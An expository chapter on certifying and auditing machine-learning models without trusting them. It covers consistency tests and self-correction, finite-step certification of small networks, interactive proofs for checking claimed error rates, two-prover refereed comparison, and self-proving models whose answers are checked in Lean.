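The 21,000 tests in the example work only if the tester knows the correct products. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also found ways to test some programs without knowing any correct answers, by checking that the program's answers are consistent with each other. The simplest of these tests is for linear functions, which satisfy f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). The tester picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks that the first two answers add up to the third.

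Let δ be the share of pairs on which this check fails. For each x, let h(x) be the most common value of f(x + y) − f(y) as y varies. If f(x) differs from h(x), the check must fail for at least half of all y, because otherwise f(x) would be the most common value. So f and h differ on at most a share 2δ of inputs. A longer argument shows that h is exactly linear if δ is small enough. Passing many random checks is therefore good evidence that the program agrees with some linear function on almost all inputs.

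The tester can then correct the remaining errors. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) gives a corrector for strings of bits, which adds a random string r to the input, runs the program on the sum, and subtracts the program's answer for r. Each of the two calls is on a random input, so if the program is wrong on a share ε of inputs, the corrected answer is wrong with probability at most 2ε.

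A program that always outputs zero passes every check, so the checks don't show which linear function a program computes. For a multiplier, the tester would run the checks on each factor in turn, holding the other fixed. Modulo 2⁶⁴, the only functions that are linear in both factors are c · a · b for some constant c, so the tester needs only one more check, that the corrected answer for 1 × 1 is 1. The program that always outputs zero fails this check.

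The invented multiplier would probably pass a few thousand of these checks, because a check on the first factor fails only if x, y or x + y is a multiple of 131,072. This does no harm, since the test only has to rule out error rates too high for the corrector to handle.

Somebody still has to find a suitable relation for each function. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes a system that searches for these relations and found one for the sigmoid σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a common component of neural networks. The ratio σ(z) / (1 − σ(z)) equals eᶻ, so its value at z is its value at z + r divided by its value at r. There is no uniform distribution over all real numbers, and computers round, so guarantees for such functions are less clean than for whole numbers. Nobody has such a relation for tasks like writing a polite refusal or naming the tumour in a scan.

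### Every length from finitely many steps

A small test can also cover inputs of any length when the computation repeats a step that has few possible cases. In schoolbook addition, each column contains two digits and perhaps a carry, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. A program that handles all 200 correctly, and also starts and stops correctly, can add numbers of any length. *Sketchpad* (2026) uses this idea to certify a small vision-language model that does arithmetic one written step at a time. Multiplying 74,829 by 6,153 takes 56 steps.

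At each step the model reads only a small part of its working, which the researchers call a view, and there are finitely many possible views. They proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that the model is right on every view if and only if it is right at every length. They also proved that the restriction to views is necessary. Without it, the model could read all its working, and the thousandth step of a long calculation would be an input nobody had tested. The model's smallest margin was on 5 + 6 with no carry, where it scored the right output 3.02 higher than any other.

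*Spec2Weights* (2026) applies the same principle to networks that a language model writes from a specification. One of these networks reads DNA three letters at a time. Starting from the network's initial state, a program applied all 64 possible triplets to every state the network reached. Because this covered every state the network can enter, it certified the network for DNA strings of every length.

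Such a certificate can depend on how a computer stores numbers. A network in *Spec2Weights* that finds shortest paths is exact for 819 steps in the common 32-bit format and wrong from step 820. In 16-bit formats it is wrong from the first step. Developers often convert models to smaller formats to save memory, so they would need to certify the converted model again.

Both of these methods certify the network itself, but in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) mostly certify something extracted from it. They used examples of the schoolbook method to train small networks to move around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. For binary multiplication, they trained on 100 examples with factors of at most five digits, and the networks passed tests with factors of up to 1,000 digits. The tests included random numbers and, because of the Neural GPU's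 failures, numbers made of one repeated digit.

Those tests still covered only a few of the possible numbers, so the researchers extracted a small finite-state machine from each trained network. This machine is a table that gives the next action for every internal state and symbol, and they proved that it follows the schoolbook method exactly. To extend the proof to the original network, they had to assume that small numerical errors don't build up and change its actions, which they could support only with measurements. A cautious user could avoid relying on this assumption by running the extracted machine instead.

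None of this applies to ordinary chatbots, because a language model that processes the whole conversation before producing each word has no short list of possible inputs.

### Help from a prover nobody has to trust

Even if a task has no useful structure, the model's owner may know a great deal about how well the model performs, but the owner also has a reason to exaggerate. Interactive proofs, introduced in the 1980s, let a weak verifier check the claims of a powerful prover without trusting it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the two standard conditions. The proof system is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability, and sound if no prover, whatever its strategy, has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

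*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a classic example. A prover claims that two networks of dots and lines differ in more than the names of their dots. The verifier secretly picks one, renames its dots at random, shows the prover the result, and asks which network it came from. If the claim is true, a powerful prover can always tell. If it is false, the prover can only guess, and has less than one chance in 900,000 of guessing right 20 times in a row.

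Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff brought this approach to machine learning in 2021 with PAC verification (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The prover supplies a model h and claims that it is nearly the best in some class of models, such as all linear classifiers. Writing L for a model's expected error, the verifier wants to be sure that

L(h) ≤ α · (the lowest L in the class) + ε.

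This can hold for a bad model if every other model in the class is also bad.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) describes a related technique for bounding one model's error. To bound the error to within η, the verifier sends the prover about 1/η² inputs and asks for the right answers. Among them the verifier hides about 1/η inputs whose answers it already knows. If η is 1%, that is on the order of 10,000 inputs and 100 known answers. The prover can't tell which answers the verifier knows, so it can't safely lie about many of the inputs.

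Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study the more everyday claim that a model has a particular error rate or other average score. They write g for the gap between claims accurate enough to accept and claims wrong enough to reject. An unaided tester has to evaluate the model about 1/g² times, but with a prover's help about 1/g evaluations are enough.

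Their simplest method is spot-checking. Suppose an owner claims an error rate of 10%, and an auditor wants to catch claims that are off by more than 3 points:

1. The auditor collects 18,500 fresh inputs and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner runs the model on all of them, judges each answer, and returns the 18,500 verdicts.
3. The auditor checks that the reported error rate is within 1 point of 10%.
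4. The auditor re-evaluates 300 inputs chosen at random, and rejects the claim if any verdict was false.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample's error rate is within 1 point of the true rate with probability at least 95%. When it is, and the claim is off by more than 3 points, the owner has to falsify more than 1% of the verdicts to bring the sample's error rate within 1 point of the claim. The chance that 300 random checks miss all the false verdicts is then at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A bad claim therefore gets through at most about 10% of the time.

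An auditor working alone would need about 8,200 evaluations to draw a similar distinction. To catch claims that are off by 0.3 points, an auditor would need about 820,000 evaluations alone, or about 3,000 with the owner's help. Couteau and colleagues also give a more elaborate protocol that needs about as many evaluations but can send much less data.

The owner still evaluates the model about 1/g² times, and the auditor still has to collect about 1/g² fresh inputs. Couteau and colleagues proved that no protocol can avoid collecting about that many inputs when the true rate is well away from 0% and 100%, however many rounds of questions the auditor asks. The inputs are the auditor's only independent evidence about the population, so a dishonest owner can describe an imaginary population in which the claim is true. Detecting this takes about as many inputs as telling a fair coin from a slightly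 biased one takes flips. So the method saves most when inputs are easy to collect and answers are expensive to judge, as when doctors have to read them.

A prover helps much less when failures are very rare. A tester without a prover who sees no failures needs only about 3/g evaluations to rule out a failure rate of g, and the auditor in Couteau and colleagues' setting also needs at least some multiple of 1/g.

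The auditor can make sampling easier by using synthetic inputs from a public generator. If the generator is seeded with a lottery draw held after the owner has fixed the model, anyone can reproduce the test set. The owner evaluates the model on it once, and any number of auditors can each check the result with about 1/g calls to the generator and 1/g evaluations. But the certificate then applies to the generator's inputs, and it carries over to real users' inputs only if the two distributions are close, which the protocol doesn't check.

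Disagreement about the verdicts is harder to fix. Couteau and colleagues give a protocol for cases where the owner and the auditor would judge a share ρ of answers differently, but it works only if g is greater than 2ρ. When the makers of Humanity's Last Exam audited it, experts disagreed with about 15% of the public answers. If an owner and an auditor disagreed that often, the protocol couldn't certify accuracy more finely than 30 points.

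The theorems also assume that the model stays fixed. They do not cover an owner who changes the model after seeing the test inputs, or who submits one model for the audit and sells another.

### Two rival provers

Canetti and colleagues consider an auditor with two provers, at least one of them honest. The provers could be two companies, each promoting its own model for predicting how proteins interact. To check a prediction about one protein, a laboratory may have to make the protein, purify it and image it with an electron microscope. The auditor wants to find out which model is better while paying for as few experiments as possible.

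The auditor needs to check at most one item. The auditor draws a random sample of proteins and asks both companies what each model predicts and what the right answer is. If the companies agree about everything, their reports are true, because one of them is honest. If they disagree, the auditor checks one disputed item. The company that was wrong about that item is lying, so the auditor believes the other one about everything else.

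To pick a model whose error rate is within η of the better one's, this method still takes about 1/η² random inputs, which is impractical if both models are very accurate. Suppose the invented multiplier competes with a rival that errs only when the first factor is one more than a multiple of 262,144. The rival errs half as often, but exactly one of the two would be wrong on only about eleven of a million random pairs.

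Canetti and colleagues solve this by sampling only inputs on which the models disagree. The invented multiplier makes two thirds of the errors on those inputs and its rival makes one third, so a sample of 100 such inputs would almost certainly show which model is better. Finding 100 by random testing would take about 8.7 million pairs, so the auditor asks the provers to supply them through a protocol that guarantees a fair sample.

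The auditor can do this by putting all the disagreements in order and picking one at a random position, say the 5,000th. A dishonest prover might name the wrong one, so the auditor needs a way to settle disputes about how many come before it. If the provers give different totals for a range of inputs, they must also differ about at least one of its halves. The auditor can keep halving the range until the dispute concerns a single input, then check that input.

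When inputs are drawn uniformly and answers are either right or wrong, the method picks a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times the lower of the two models' error rates, for any ε the auditor chooses. The auditor checks the correct answer for only one input and exchanges an amount of data that grows with 1/ε² and with a fixed power of the input's length. With only one prover, a comparable guarantee would require checking the correct answer for almost every possible input. For other distributions and scoring rules, the factor rises to 3 + ε.

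The auditor must be able to choose which input to check and must know the input distribution. Canetti and colleagues proved that an auditor without either of these abilities needs at least about 1/η right answers to choose a model to within η, even with two provers.

Provers who know nothing about the models in advance may also have to run both on nearly every input to find the disagreements, which is infeasible for pairs of 64-bit numbers. Reading the weights doesn't help in general, because a fast way to find the disagreements would also solve 3-SAT quickly. In the multiplier example, provers who already knew the two faults could list the disagreements easily.

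If the auditor accepts a small fixed error as well as the factor of 1 + ε, the work becomes manageable. For ε = 0.1 and a fixed error of 0.1%, the provers need on the order of 100,000 inputs and about 100 right answers.

The assumption that one prover is honest is easier to meet when the two are competitors, since each gains by exposing the other's errors. It fails if they collude or both make the same mistake. The method also only ranks the models, so the better one may still be bad.

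### Answers that come with proofs

Bob, the student with the algebra question, needs to know whether 42 is right, not which model is better or how often it errs. Amit and colleagues address this by training a self-proving model to convince a fixed verifier that each of its answers is correct.

They demonstrated it with greatest common divisors. Suppose a model says that the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462 is 21. As proof it adds the numbers −3 and 7. The verifier checks that 21 divides both numbers and that

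−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

Because 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21, any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide 21, and so can't be larger than 21. The verifier can check this with a little arithmetic and doesn't need to know anything about the model.

Testers can measure how often the model produces an acceptable proof only as an average over a stated distribution of questions. But soundness is a worst-case guarantee, so it holds for every question, including those the model always gets wrong. A bad model leaves Bob without an answer more often, but it has at most a small chance of getting a wrong answer accepted.

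Producing acceptable proofs can be hard even for strong models. Shu and colleagues made 100 test cases in which an agent must convince a verifier whose chance of accepting a false claim is at most about one in eight million. Over three runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded on an average of 62 cases and GPT-5.6-Terra on 41. On the 40 cases that required several rounds of questions and answers, the averages were 21 and 9. Sometimes an agent found the right method but broke the protocol's rules or ran out of time. The researchers kept only cases that at least one weaker model had failed, so the scores don't show how often agents would succeed on typical proof tasks.

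Mathematics has the most developed verifiers of this kind. Shu and colleagues describe language-model agents that now find proofs in frontier mathematics and sometimes write them in Lean so that a computer can check them.

Lean checks each step of such a proof with a small core program that applies fixed rules of logic, whether a person or a model wrote the steps. A reader has to trust that core, the computers it runs on and the axioms, but not the model. The theorem would be just as secure if the model had produced a thousand wrong proofs first or failed on most other problems, so no benchmark score has any bearing on whether the proof is right.

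A reader also has to know that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem. Lean can't check this and would accept a proof of a badly worded statement. Some of its conventions are also easy to overlook. For example, in Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 5 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. If a formal statement depends on such a case, its proof may establish something other than what its author intended. People therefore have to read the statement and the definitions it uses. This is usually far less work than reading a long proof, and for a famous conjecture many experts can do it.

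For software, stating what to prove is often the harder part. A proof assistant can check that a sorting program always returns a list in increasing order, but a program that always returns an empty list would also pass. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. A large system may have thousands of requirements, including some that nobody wrote down, such as the function name get_annotation in SWE-bench Verified.

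Many tasks have no formal statement. Hammond and Adam-Day discuss code that has to match a description in ordinary language, and propose training a neural network as the verifier. This may well work better than trusting the prover, but the verifier must be sound against every prover, including one that searches for its mistakes, and researchers can only estimate that soundness from examples. KataGo's defences held against the old attackers but failed against new ones, and a learned verifier could fail in the same way.

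A check is also of little use if it finishes too late. Bob can throw away an answer whose proof fails and ask again, but an aircraft that needs collision advice within a second can't wait for another attempt. Its engineers need either a guarantee about the network before takeoff or a simpler system that takes over when the check fails.
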